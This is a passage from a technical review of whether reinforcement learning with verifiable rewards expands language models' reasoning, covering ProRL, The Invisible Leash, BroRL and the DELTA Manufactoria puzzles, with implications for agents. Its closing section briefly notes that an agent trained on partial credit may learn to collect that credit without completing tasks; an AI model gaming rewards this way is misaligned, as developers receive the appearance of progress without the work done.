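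The paper's own tables contradict the statement that base models always win at large k. MATH500 was the out-of-domain test in the comparison of algorithms, since none of the training problems came from it. With 256 attempts, all six RL-trained models scored higher on MATH500 than the base model did, with scores of 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%.

On MATH500 at k = 256, the longer GRPO run led the base model by one point at step 150, but it had fallen behind by step 300 and trailed by 0.8 points at step 450. These differences amount to between one and six of the 500 problems, and the base model was already above 96%, which left RL little room to show an advantage. This result is therefore weak evidence for either side. The 5.2-point drop on the 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems is much harder to attribute to chance.

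### If agents behaved the same way

If these results carried over to agents unchanged, RL would make an agent far more reliable at tasks its base model completes once in a hundred or once in a thousand attempts, but would add few tasks beyond those. That could still make a great practical difference, because an agent that books the right flight once in a hundred attempts becomes useful if training raises its success rate to nine in ten. Developers could estimate the limit of a training run in advance by sampling the base model many times. To raise that limit, they would need a better base model or demonstrations from a stronger one. During a long run on a narrow set of tasks, the agent would also gradually lose some of its rarer abilities.

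Single-answer problems differ from agent tasks in ways that could weaken each of these predictions. A model solving an AIME problem gets no new information after reading the question, so a second attempt begins where the first did. An agent gets new information from the environment's responses, and RL may teach it to use that information better. Yue and colleagues list the lack of multi-turn interaction as one possible reason for the limit they found, and suggest agents with tools as one way past it.

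Resampling is also a less realistic alternative to training when each attempt is long. A thousand attempts at a day's work on a large program take far more compute than a thousand attempts at a competition problem, and an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot always start again from the same state. Even if a base model would eventually catch up on such tasks, it could do so only at a value of k too large to be practical.

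## Two thousand steps and more: prolonged training of a small model

In May 2025, researchers at NVIDIA challenged the view that RL only reweights what a model can already do. They argued that other teams had stopped training too early and concentrated on subjects such as mathematics, where base models had little left to discover. Their project, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), ran for about 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, compared with 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' mathematics run. They reported puzzles that the trained model solved every time and the base model never solved, however many attempts it got.

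Their follow-up, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes the training in detail. The base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The 136,000 training tasks included 40,000 mathematics problems, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming problems and 10,000 instruction-following exercises. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a program that generates and checks about a hundred kinds of puzzle. At 256 problems per step, 2,000 steps make about four passes through this collection, whereas Yue and colleagues' model went through its small training set about 29 times.

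Mathematics and science answers scored 1 or 0, but the other tasks gave partial credit. For example, a program that passed six of ten tests scored 0.6. Partial credit reduces the all-fail problem because a group with no complete solution can still contain better and worse attempts.

The introduction to *Scaling Up RL* lists gains of 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 54.8 in logic puzzles, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in following instructions. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron Research Reasoning Qwen 1.5B*, the average puzzle score rose from 4.24 before training to 59.06 after it, a fourteenfold increase. The mathematics average rose by 15.7 points, from 44.45 to 60.14, or 35% in relative terms. The results section of *Scaling Up RL* also gives 15.7 points. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which another team had trained from the same base model on mathematics alone, already averaged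 54.54, so about ten of the 15.7 points did not depend on ProRL's longer and broader run.

### Keeping a long run from collapsing

Long RL runs are prone to entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a small set early in training. GRPO learns little once the attempts at a task are nearly identical, so the NVIDIA team sampled at a high temperature, 1.2, to keep them varied. At 0.6, training became unstable early on. But the higher temperature only delayed the collapse, so they added four other measures.

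The first, decoupled clipping, changes how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Let $r$ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model sampled the batch. With advantage $A$, the token contributes

$$\min\big(rA,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

to the objective. For a successful attempt, this stops growing once $r$ exceeds $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, and the push on that token ends. GRPO normally uses the same limit in both directions. With a limit of 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 1% to about 1.2%, and the token needs about 22 such rises to reach 50%. ProRL kept the lower limit at 0.2 and raised the upper one to 0.4, which cuts the number to about 12. Rare choices that lead to success can therefore become common sooner.

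Dynamic sampling, which ProRL took from DAPO, discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail. It makes training more efficient, but a problem the model never solves still contributes nothing.

The third measure is a KL penalty towards a reference model, initially the base model. If $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's, the penalty for that token is proportional to

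$$\rho - \log \rho - 1.$$

This expression is zero when the two models give a token the same probability. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, ρ is 0.2 and the expression equals 0.81. ProRL multiplied this penalty by only 0.0001, but it accumulates over tokens and grows as the model moves away from its reference. Eventually it can dominate the objective and stop progress.

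The fourth measure, a periodic reset, removes this obstacle. The team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training and cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. In the example, 0.5 becomes the new reference probability and the penalty returns to zero. The penalty limits the model's drift between resets but not its total drift from the base model.

The team adjusted the schedule as training progressed, dividing it into eight runs and intervening when progress stalled or something went wrong. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell sharply, then improved after a reset. During the third run, the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the team penalized unfinished responses in the next two runs. In later runs, they doubled the attempts per problem to 32, then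 returned to 16 and doubled the maximum response length.

The interventions complicate the claim about duration, because they changed other things besides the number of steps. The team also chose when to intervene by watching scores on subsets of the benchmarks it later reported, including AIME 2024 and a graph-colouring puzzle. This probably raised the final scores a little, but it could hardly explain gains of 50 points.

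### What happened to the puzzles

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more attempts per puzzle, up to 16,384. Two of the researchers, Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi, had also worked on ProRL. The table shows nine of the fifteen puzzle settings they tested, with the base model's score first and the ProRL model's second.

| Puzzle | k = 1 | k = 256 | Largest k measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, standard | 14.0% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% (1,024) |
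| Palindrome generation | 15.4% / 92.3% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% (1,024) |
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18.0% | 36.0% / 100% | 100% / 100% (8,192) |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% / 88.1% | 28.7% / 100% | 90.1% / 100% (4,096) |
| ARC 1D (inferring a rule for rows of digits) | 1.0% / 4.0% | 39.7% / 57.1% | 57.0% / 68.0% (2,048) |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 2.4% / 9.7% | 20.9% / 32.5% | 34.5% / 49.2% (16,384) |
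| Leg counting | 4.0% / 28.0% | 32.0% / 30.0% | 40.0% / 30.0% (1,024) |
| Family relationships | 14.0% / 84.0% | 90.0% / 86.0% | 100% / 88.0% (1,024) |
| Power function | 46.5% / 62.4% | 100% / 90.1% | 100% / 90.1% (1,024) |

Graph colouring with 20 vertices comes closest to the original claim. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The trained model solved 88% of these puzzles at the first attempt, while the base model solved none with one or two attempts. The base model solved 90% when given 4,096 attempts, so for most of these puzzles training made a very rare success reliable, although at 256 attempts it still looks like a large expansion of what the model can solve. The dice puzzles show the same pattern, and the base model solved 100% of them with 8,192 attempts.

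BoxNet is better evidence for expansion. The trained model's lead grew from 7 points at one attempt to 15 points at 16,384 attempts, so the base model was not catching up. The model card also lists BoxNet as out of distribution, which suggests the gain carried over from other tasks. The gain is modest, and about half of the puzzles remained unsolved by either model.

On leg counting, family relationships and powers, the trained model was ahead when given few attempts but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Its score on powers stayed at 90.1% from the eighth attempt onwards, while the base model solved every puzzle within 32 attempts. On these tasks, the trained model lost solutions that the base model could find easily, despite a long run with all four measures.

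The exact values at large k may be unreliable. On 20-vertex graph colouring, the base model's score rises from 40.6% to 76.2% between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts. If the success rate on each puzzle is fixed, doubling the attempts should raise the expected average to at most 1 − 0.594² = 64.7%. Scores mostly move in steps of about two points, which suggests around 50 puzzles per setting. With so few, chance may explain the excess, but so could a change in the sampling or marking.

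### Unfamiliar format or missing strategy

A base model that scores 4% on puzzles might lack the necessary reasoning, or it might give its answers in a form that the checker rejects. *Scaling Up RL* reports that formatting problems were common. Reasoning Gym expects answers between special tags, but the base model kept putting them in the boxed notation used for mathematics. It therefore did badly even on simple arithmetic and algebra, and learned those tasks quickly during training.

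Wu and colleagues tried to remove this handicap by clarifying the format instructions in the prompts and accepting equivalent forms of an answer, such as a fraction in mathematical notation or a palindrome with spaces between its letters. They also wrote rules for repairing the structured lists that BoxNet requires. With these changes, the base model solved 98% of the standard prime-factorization puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 100% for the ProRL model. Across all fifteen settings, it averaged 25% with one attempt, compared with 68% for ProRL. These results suggest that formatting accounted for a substantial part of the 54.8-point gain, although the fifteen settings are not a representative sample of the 96 kinds of puzzle behind the 4.24 average.

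Formatting cannot explain the graph-colouring results in the same way. Under the more generous marking, the base model still solved only 14% of the standard puzzles in one attempt and none of the 20-vertex ones. However, it solved every standard puzzle within 64 attempts, so it could find valid colourings for these, though not reliably.

Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the puzzles where the boundary expanded. Training may have made it easier to combine operations that the base model could already perform separately, such as colouring individual points and keeping the whole colouring consistent. It may also have made correct answers follow the required format more often, even after their repairs. Neither explanation requires a new kind of strategy, and we cannot tell from the success counts which is right.

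The choice of base model also affects how impressive the gains look. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned long chains of reasoning from a much stronger model, but it was small and made many mistakes, so it had a lot to gain from RL that made its existing methods reliable. Its 7-billion-parameter counterpart, without ProRL training, scored 28.55 on the puzzles and 63.19 in mathematics. Switching to the larger distilled model therefore gave nearly half of ProRL's puzzle gain and all of its mathematics gain.

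A weak starting model can also make RL look less powerful than it is. The trained model often made little progress on the harder puzzle categories, including ARC-style pattern problems, code, cognition and games. *Scaling Up RL* attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge and suggests giving the model more examples before RL. This explanation agrees with the reweighting view that RL depends on what the model already has, even though it comes from a team arguing for expansion.

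### The Invisible Leash: a theorem and a count

The first version of *The Invisible Leash*, in July 2025, combined its experiments with a theorem. If the base model gives a correct response a probability of exactly zero, RL can never sample and reinforce it. According to the theorem, the base model could therefore already produce every correct response that the trained model can, so the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as the number of attempts goes to infinity.

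Since softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, the theorem rules out almost nothing in practice. At k = 256, training could raise a task's success rate from one in a billion to 90% without contradicting the theorem.

Wu and colleagues also gave a bound for responses that are merely very unlikely under the base model. Suppose that training adds no separate source of exploration. After one update, the probability of such a response is at most

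$$e^{b}\,(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta}),$$

where $b$ is the strength of the push towards rewarded responses, τ is the cutoff below which a response counts as very unlikely, and δ limits the KL divergence from the base model over the whole response. Since $e^b$ is at least 1, the bound reaches 1 once δ is 0.5, and then it excludes nothing. ProRL's mathematics responses averaged 6,479 tokens. An average divergence of only 0.001 per token would add up to about 6.5 over a response of that length. ProRL's resets weaken the argument further because they remove any fixed limit on divergence from the original base model.

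The revised version drops the theorem about zero probabilities and changes its title to say that RLVR "may or may not" escape its origin. Its main contribution is a count of the questions each model solved at least once. Most models were tested on mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions, but OLMo-2-1B was tested only on mathematics and OVR-7B only on visual mathematics.

| RL-trained model | Solved by both | Gained after RL | Lost after RL | Solved by neither |
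|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, first release | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

For ProRL and the two 7-billion-parameter language models, AceReason and Skywork, Wu and colleagues sampled 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 per non-mathematics question. They sampled half as many for the 14-billion-parameter models, 256 per question for OLMo, and 8,192 per question for OVR.

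Every model lost more questions than it gained. If gains and losses were equally likely, splits like ProRL's 163 to 36 and Skywork's 86 to 26 would almost never occur. The splits for Phi4, OLMo and OVR could easily be due to chance. ProRL lost about 6% of the questions its base model could solve and gained about 4% of those it could not. RL therefore sometimes takes a model past its base's measured boundary, but ProRL lost more than four times as many questions as it gained.

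Some of the losses may not be losses of reasoning ability. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of short facts, ProRL lost 26 questions and gained three. A model that guesses more widely is more likely to hit the right fact in 2,048 attempts. Lucky answers are less likely in programming, but ProRL still lost 37 programming questions across three collections and gained 16.

The mathematics results bear most directly on the objection that Yue and colleagues' training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) agrees with ProRL that many runs end after a few hundred steps, before the model has had time to explore. Yet after about 2,000 steps on a training mix that included 40,000 mathematics problems, ProRL had lost 56 mathematics questions and gained five, so longer training with broader data did not prevent narrowing in mathematics.

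ProRL's measures against entropy collapse may have preserved variety in the model's wording but not in its answers. Over five mathematics benchmarks, next-token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of final answers across 32 attempts fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Some of that fall came from the model being right more often, since correct attempts share an answer. Still, maintaining token entropy does not guarantee a wide range of solutions.

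### When more steps stop helping

NVIDIA later extended training from 2,000 to 3,000 steps. The puzzle average rose from 59.06 to 62.49 and the instruction-following score from 66.02 to 70.85, while the science score fell from 41.78 to 41.32. The second release also changed the algorithm, so even these smaller gains may not be due entirely to longer training. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* claims that pass@k also kept improving, but NVIDIA later acknowledged that the gains had diminished and that performance eventually stagnated or began to degrade.

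Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, measured the plateau by training the 3,000-step model further in two ways. One run kept the usual 16 attempts per problem. The other, called BroRL, used 512 attempts per problem and fewer problems per step.

| Continued training | Hours on 64 GPUs | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (3,000-step model) | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
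| 225 steps, 16 attempts | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 steps, 16 attempts | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 134 steps, 512 attempts | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 191 steps, 512 attempts | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The 535 extra steps at 16 attempts used about 8,600 GPU-hours, more than half of the 16,000 that *Scaling Up RL* reports for the original training. They raised scores by 0.3 points in mathematics, 0.7 in code and 0.2 in puzzles.

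More attempts help because they make it less likely that a whole group fails. By the all-fail formula, if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a success 1.6% of the time, and a group of 512 contains one 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues add a second reason. In their simplified model of one training step, rewarding sampled correct tokens and punishing sampled incorrect ones always raises the total probability of correct tokens. Unsampled tokens can work against this, because a batch with positive rewards on balance takes probability away from them, including from correct ones. More samples reduce this loss because they leave fewer correct tokens unsampled.

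In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, very large groups eliminated these losses. Real problems have far more possible responses, and 512 attempts cannot cover them. With equal training compute, BroRL's advantage was also small, averaging 0.33 percentage points over more than 10,000 test questions. On some benchmarks neither method produced consistent gains. Since these are one-attempt scores, they show that the model could still improve after the plateau but not whether its boundary widened.

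Changing the tasks also restarted progress. RLVE trains on generated problems whose difficulty adjusts to the model's ability. Starting from the same 3,000-step model, it raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 51.93 to 56.51 and AIME 2025 accuracy from 33.96 to 39.84, according to the model card *Nemotron Research Reasoning Qwen 1.5B v2 RLVE*. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could therefore still learn more after it plateaued. A model may have little left to learn from a set of tasks once it always solves some and always fails the rest.

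### More steps for an agent

None of these experiments involved an agent that acts over several turns, but they suggest what longer training could do for one. If longer training makes each step of a software task more reliable, tasks that the agent almost never finished may become routine, as 20-vertex graph colouring did for ProRL. Practice on shorter tasks can help with longer ones that share the same steps. Partial credit can provide a training signal before the first complete success, and later experiments with staged rewards test this directly.

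Longer training is much less promising for a task whose necessary steps never appear in the agent's attempts or in related tasks. Two thousand steps, each with 256 tasks and 16 attempts per task, require 8.2 million attempts. If each attempt took ten minutes in a simulated office or code repository, the run would need about 1.4 million hours of environment time, although many attempts could run in parallel. After a plateau like ProRL's, repeating the same tasks for longer would use a lot of compute to gain a fraction of a point. A developer would have more reason to try new tasks of suitable difficulty, larger groups of attempts or a better starting model. Checking pass@k on older tasks during the run would also matter, because one-attempt scores can rise while the agent loses solutions it used to find.

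## Program puzzles the base model never solved

ProRL's results are hard to interpret because its training mixed about a hundred kinds of puzzle with mathematics, code and science, and because the base model often matched the trained one when given thousands of attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They chose one family of programming puzzles that the base model never solved, even with 128 attempts per puzzle, and trained the model until it solved nearly all of them.

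The puzzles come from DELTA, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues built to test whether RL can teach a model to solve a family of problems that it always fails, and whether what it learns carries over to different problems. DELTA includes competitive programming, database queries, formal proofs and simulations of bouncing balls, but the main evidence on the first question comes from a game called Manufactoria.

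### A factory in an invented language

In Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010, the player builds a factory that sorts robots, each carrying a strip of coloured tape. Players originally drew the factory on a grid, but Sun and colleagues replaced the drawing with a small text language, in which a program is a list of named nodes and the robot moves from one to the next. A puller node removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on that colour. A painter node adds a colour to the end of the tape. The program accepts a robot by sending it to the end node, and rejects it by sending it nowhere or into an endless loop. The prompt explains these rules and gives a short example program.

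Sun and colleagues generated 14 families of puzzles. In the family called HAS, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR), and reject every other tape. A puller destroys what it reads, so the program cannot simply reread it. It must track how much of the sequence it has found, and the simplest way is to use a different node for each stage: nothing yet, B, BR and BRR. The expected colour moves the robot to the next stage. The other colours are harder to handle. If a blue arrives after BRR, the match is broken, but that blue may begin a new BRRR, so the robot should go to the "B" node rather than back to the start.

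Sun and colleagues give three reasons why these puzzles lie outside the model's earlier training. The text language is new, and solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites. The puzzle families are new too. They also argue that having only two types of node requires strategies unlike those of ordinary programming.

The first two reasons are convincing, but the third is weak for HAS. A program that finds a sequence by tracking how much of it has matched is a finite-state machine, a standard topic in computer science courses. The base model could already produce this idea. Sun and colleagues published a failed attempt at the BRRR puzzle in which it proposed a finite-state machine and wrote a table of states much like the correct one. Its program then rejected the tape at the first unexpected colour, so it could recognize BRRR only at the front. The model also wrote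 that its program would accept BBRRR, which the program's routing rules reject. As printed, the program also lacks the keyword that makes each node a puller.

After training, the model solved the puzzle with the same general plan, but now it sent the robot back to the right stage after each mismatch and added nodes to handle yellow and green tape. In this example, RL taught the model to implement a plan it already had, in a language it had not used before.

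### From zero to nearly every puzzle

The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues used 742 HAS puzzles for training and 100 for testing. At each step of GRPO, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the model.

Under the strict reward, a program earned 1 if it passed all the puzzle's test cases and 0 otherwise. Training made no progress.

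With partial credit, each program's reward was the fraction of test cases it passed. The reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.

The third method began with partial credit and then switched to the strict reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%. It then rose abruptly, and by the end of training the model's pass@k had gone from zero to nearly 100%.

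Sun and colleagues call this sudden rise "grokking", a term from earlier work on supervised learning, where a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to succeed on new ones. The Manufactoria model was still failing its training puzzles during the plateau, so the two cases are alike mainly in the shape of their learning curves.

Training the larger Nemotron-14B on HAS produced a similar plateau and rise, as did training the Qwen model on bouncing-ball simulations and on REGEX, a family of Manufactoria puzzles about matching patterns. The REGEX run later collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles. A developer using this method would therefore need to keep testing the model and know when to stop training.

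### Why partial credit has to come first, and then go

While every program fails, GRPO gets no signal from the strict reward, but it does from partial credit. Suppose a BRRR puzzle has ten test tapes: five without BRRR, one that starts with it, and four that contain it later. A program that rejects every tape scores 0.5. A working version of the base model's plan, which finds BRRR only at the front, scores 0.6. GRPO can reinforce the second program even though both are wrong.

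GRPO's advantage formula also suggests why partial credit eventually stalls. Imagine a group of 16 programs in which eight score 0.5, seven score 0.9 and one scores 1.0. The advantages are:

| Program's score | Number of programs | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | −0.99 | −0.26 |
| 0.9 | 7 | +0.93 | −0.26 |
| 1.0 | 1 | +1.42 | +3.87 |

Partial credit reinforces the seven near misses, taken together, much more than the one correct program, so the model learns to write more near misses. The strict reward reinforces only correct programs, so it has nothing to reinforce until the model begins to write some.

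After the switch, a small fraction of attempts succeeded. Each training step involved 768 attempts, so a correct program appears about once every 13 steps at a success rate of 0.01%, and about three times every four steps at 0.1%. Because all HAS puzzles have the same kind of solution, reinforcing a correct program for one sequence also helps with others, and the additional successes provide more training signal.

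Growth of this kind can look sudden when it isn't. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold improvement but is almost invisible on a chart with a linear scale. Another hundredfold improvement takes the model from 1% to 100%. The model may therefore have been improving steadily throughout the plateau, so the abrupt rise doesn't establish Sun and colleagues' suggestion that it found the key idea at that moment.

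A theoretical model supports this more gradual account. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It could already perform each operation perfectly and had to learn to carry out long chains of them, with a reward only for the final answer. Training on short chains made slightly longer ones solvable, which then helped with even longer ones. Progress was smooth when the chain lengths were close together, but when there was a large gap between them, the reward stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. A plateau followed by a jump can therefore occur even when the model learns no new individual operation.

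### Other ways off the plateau

Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the 450-step wait. First they stored successful attempts and added up to three of them to the group whenever the same puzzle came up again. This technique, called experience replay, made the rise start earlier, but improvement after that was slower than in the ordinary run, probably because the stored attempts came from older versions of the model.

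They then combined replay with feedback during the attempt. When the model finished a program, they showed it the test cases it had failed and let it continue writing. The rise again came earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its original program even after being shown the failed tests.

Easier puzzles could also replace the partial-credit stage. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. In COMPR puzzles, the program must read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult, but the model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, while its score stayed low after COMPR. REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns in the tape, so the result seems to have depended on shared structure and not on difficulty alone.

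Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same thing in a different puzzle. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a network with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded, and RL with a strict reward did not improve it. RL worked when they added an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five nodes, but not when the added puzzles had only two branches or had branches only two nodes long. With two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. Training on all four sizes together also worked, so a developer doesn't always have to know in advance which easier puzzles will help.

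Prakash and Buvanesh also tested several methods that score the intermediate steps of an attempt, and all of them failed. One of these, VinePPO, scores a step by having the model finish the attempt several times from that point. If none of the continuations reaches the right answer, every step gets the same low score. Manufactoria's test cases, by contrast, give credit even when the model never solves a puzzle. In another experiment, the continuations came from separately trained models that could solve the hard puzzle 65% or 85% of the time. These continuations produced a signal for many steps, but the model in training still failed and often filled its responses with repeated words or characters. A more detailed reward is therefore not enough unless it leads the model towards complete solutions.

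Partial credit failed in Manufactoria too, on a family of puzzles called PREPEND. In a typical puzzle, the program must put blue and red at the beginning of the tape. The fraction of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

The rules of the game suggest a reason. Painters can add colours only at the end, so the program has to rotate the tape. One solution is to paint a yellow marker at the end, followed by blue and red. The program then moves each original colour from the front to the back until it reaches the marker, which it removes. A program that does only half of this gets almost every tape wrong. Partial credit can guide the model towards a solution only if incomplete programs pass more tests as they get closer to it.

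### Three kinds of transfer

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used the bouncing-ball problems. The model had to write a program that calculates where polygonal balls will be at a given time as they bounce inside polygonal containers. Training covered six basic types of problem, with 1,000 problems each: rotating balls, rotating containers, moving containers, gravity, several containers and several balls.

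The base model could already solve some of the basic problems, so this run used the strict reward from the start. It lasted 300 steps, and success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. Sun and colleagues then tested three kinds of transfer, which they call exploratory, compositional and transformative.

| Test | Success after RL |
|---|---|
| New problems at the basic training level | 70–85% |
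| Exploratory: easy tier, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Exploratory: medium tier | 15–50% |
| Exploratory: hard tier | below 10% |
| Compositional: two trained skills in one problem | 60–70% |
| Transformative: special repeating paths | near 0% |

Before training, the model rarely solved the harder problems and almost never solved the combined ones. The combined problems included a container that moves and rotates, and a moving container with gravity. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills combined well because a programmer can often merge two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new method.

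The transformative problems involved paths that repeat exactly. In one construction, a ball bounces between two polygons with the same centre and the same number of sides, n, which rotate together at angular speed ω. If the ball travels at speed v and the gap between them is Δ, each crossing takes Δ/v. The ball keeps bouncing along the same line if the polygons line up again by the end of each crossing:

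$$\omega \, \frac{\Delta}{v} = k \cdot \frac{2\pi}{n},$$

where k is a whole number. For squares, this means a quarter turn, or several quarter turns, per crossing. Sun and colleagues read the near-zero score as a failure to find a different kind of solution, one that uses this regularity.

That reading is uncertain, because an accurate general simulator would produce the repeating paths without any special insight. The failure could mean only that the model's programs were inaccurate. The falling scores on the harder tiers, which have faster balls and tighter containers, also suggest inaccuracy. These results also provide little evidence about Manufactoria, because the transfer experiment used a different task, which the base model could sometimes solve and which was often used to test language models. No comparable experiment shows what a model trained on HAS can do on other tasks.

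### How much of the claim survives

Sun and colleagues conclude that RL can discover strategies the base model "could not execute". One difficulty is that 128 failed attempts at a single puzzle still allow a success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is stronger for the puzzle family as a whole. If the base model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed all 12,800, which puts its average success rate below about 0.023%.

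Even so, a larger sample might have found solutions. As *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows, if a model has probability q of solving a problem within k attempts, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is

$$(1-q)^{n/k}.$$

If the base model has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 8,192 attempts, it still has a 99% chance of failing 128 times in a row. On some of ProRL's puzzles, results changed substantially between 128 attempts and several thousand. Sun and colleagues did not report a test with several thousand attempts for HAS.

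The practical result holds up well despite this objection. Even if the base model's success rate was as high as 0.023%, training raised it more than four-thousandfold, which the strict reward alone had failed to do. Someone who could make only a few hundred attempts would probably never have solved HAS with the base model, but would solve it with the trained one.

The second difficulty is that partial credit gives the model information from the person who designed the task. That person has to choose test cases that reward useful progress, just as someone had to choose REGEX rather than COMPR as preparation. RL took the model from complete failure to success using guidance about how close each attempt was, not just the final outcome. But the test cases never showed the model a correct program. It learned from programs it had written itself, which makes this different from imitating a stronger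 model.

Partial credit doesn't seem to help in the same way when the model can already succeed sometimes. In ordinary programming tasks, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the fraction of tests passed sped up early learning. By the end of training, this reward did slightly better than the strict reward when the model had one attempt, but worse when it had many. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) likewise reports experiments in which none of the more detailed rewards beat a reward for the outcome alone, on average. In DELTA, a short period of partial credit did make learning on REGEX faster and steadier, although the base model could already solve some of those puzzles. On HAS, its distinctive benefit was producing the first successes.

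The third difficulty is that HAS is a very narrow family. The 100 test puzzles ask for different colour sequences, but the same method solves them all. This makes learning through RL easier, because each success helps with the whole family. In a mixed collection of problems, one success may help with little else.

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics training problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of these problems stayed below 10% after training, even though the model had sometimes produced correct answers to them during it. Replaying successful attempts didn't help, nor did sampling larger groups of attempts. The updates from these problems had little in common with those from the rest of the training set, so progress on other problems did not carry over.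 Many of the correct answers also rested on faulty reasoning.

HAS is narrow, which may explain why its result differs so much from those of broader studies. In six of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of what the RL-trained model solved, compared with 100% on HAS. Sun and colleagues argue that large mixed collections hide this kind of learning because the model trains on each hard problem too rarely to get through a long plateau. Their explanation is plausible. One family of problems is enough to refute the claim that RL can never solve tasks on which the base model scores zero at pass@128, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

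The evidence is weakest on whether the model learned a new strategy. As in the earlier example of a ten-step task, greater reliability at known steps could explain the whole gain. A HAS program for a five-colour sequence requires 20 routing decisions, four at each of five stages. If these are independent, raising the reliability of each from 60% to 99% would raise the program's success rate from about one in 27,000 to 82%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers this explanation for other tasks that models failed in all 128 attempts before RL and could solve afterwards.

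The two published BRRR attempts fit that explanation, since the base model's plan was already close to the right one. But two attempts are only an example, and a success will always contain some step that a failure lacks. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) controlled for this by comparing RL-trained models' solutions with their base models' failures, and base models' solutions with the RL-trained models' failures. One researcher then checked a sample of the apparently new steps without knowing which model had written them. Ten of 26 held up for the RL-trained models and nine of 19 for the base models, so new steps were no more typical of the models that had been through RL.

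### Tasks with no partial credit

For agents, DELTA's most encouraging result is that RL can train a model to reliably solve a task that the base model failed in all of a hundred attempts. But RL needed either partial credit or a closely related set of easier tasks, and many agent environments offer neither. For example, a program that scores a flight-booking task may check only the final booking, so an agent that found the right flight but entered the wrong date gets the same reward as one that never opened the website.

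*LegoEnv* (2026) used such a reward to train Qwen3.8-27B in agent environments, with a program checking only whether the task was complete. Of 220 particularly exploratory tasks, the model solved 48 at least once during training and never solved the other 172. It had only 16 attempts at each, and at a 5% success rate all 16 would fail 44% of the time, so the model may have been able to solve many of the 172 with more attempts. Still, it had no successes on those tasks to learn from.

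Developers could add checks for intermediate progress, such as finding the right flight or entering the correct date. The HAS results suggest using these checks until the agent first completes the task, then rewarding only completion. Otherwise, the agent may learn to collect partial credit. The PREPEND results suggest this will not always work. When an agent must carry out a whole procedure before its score improves, developers may need to build easier versions of the task that require the same procedure.

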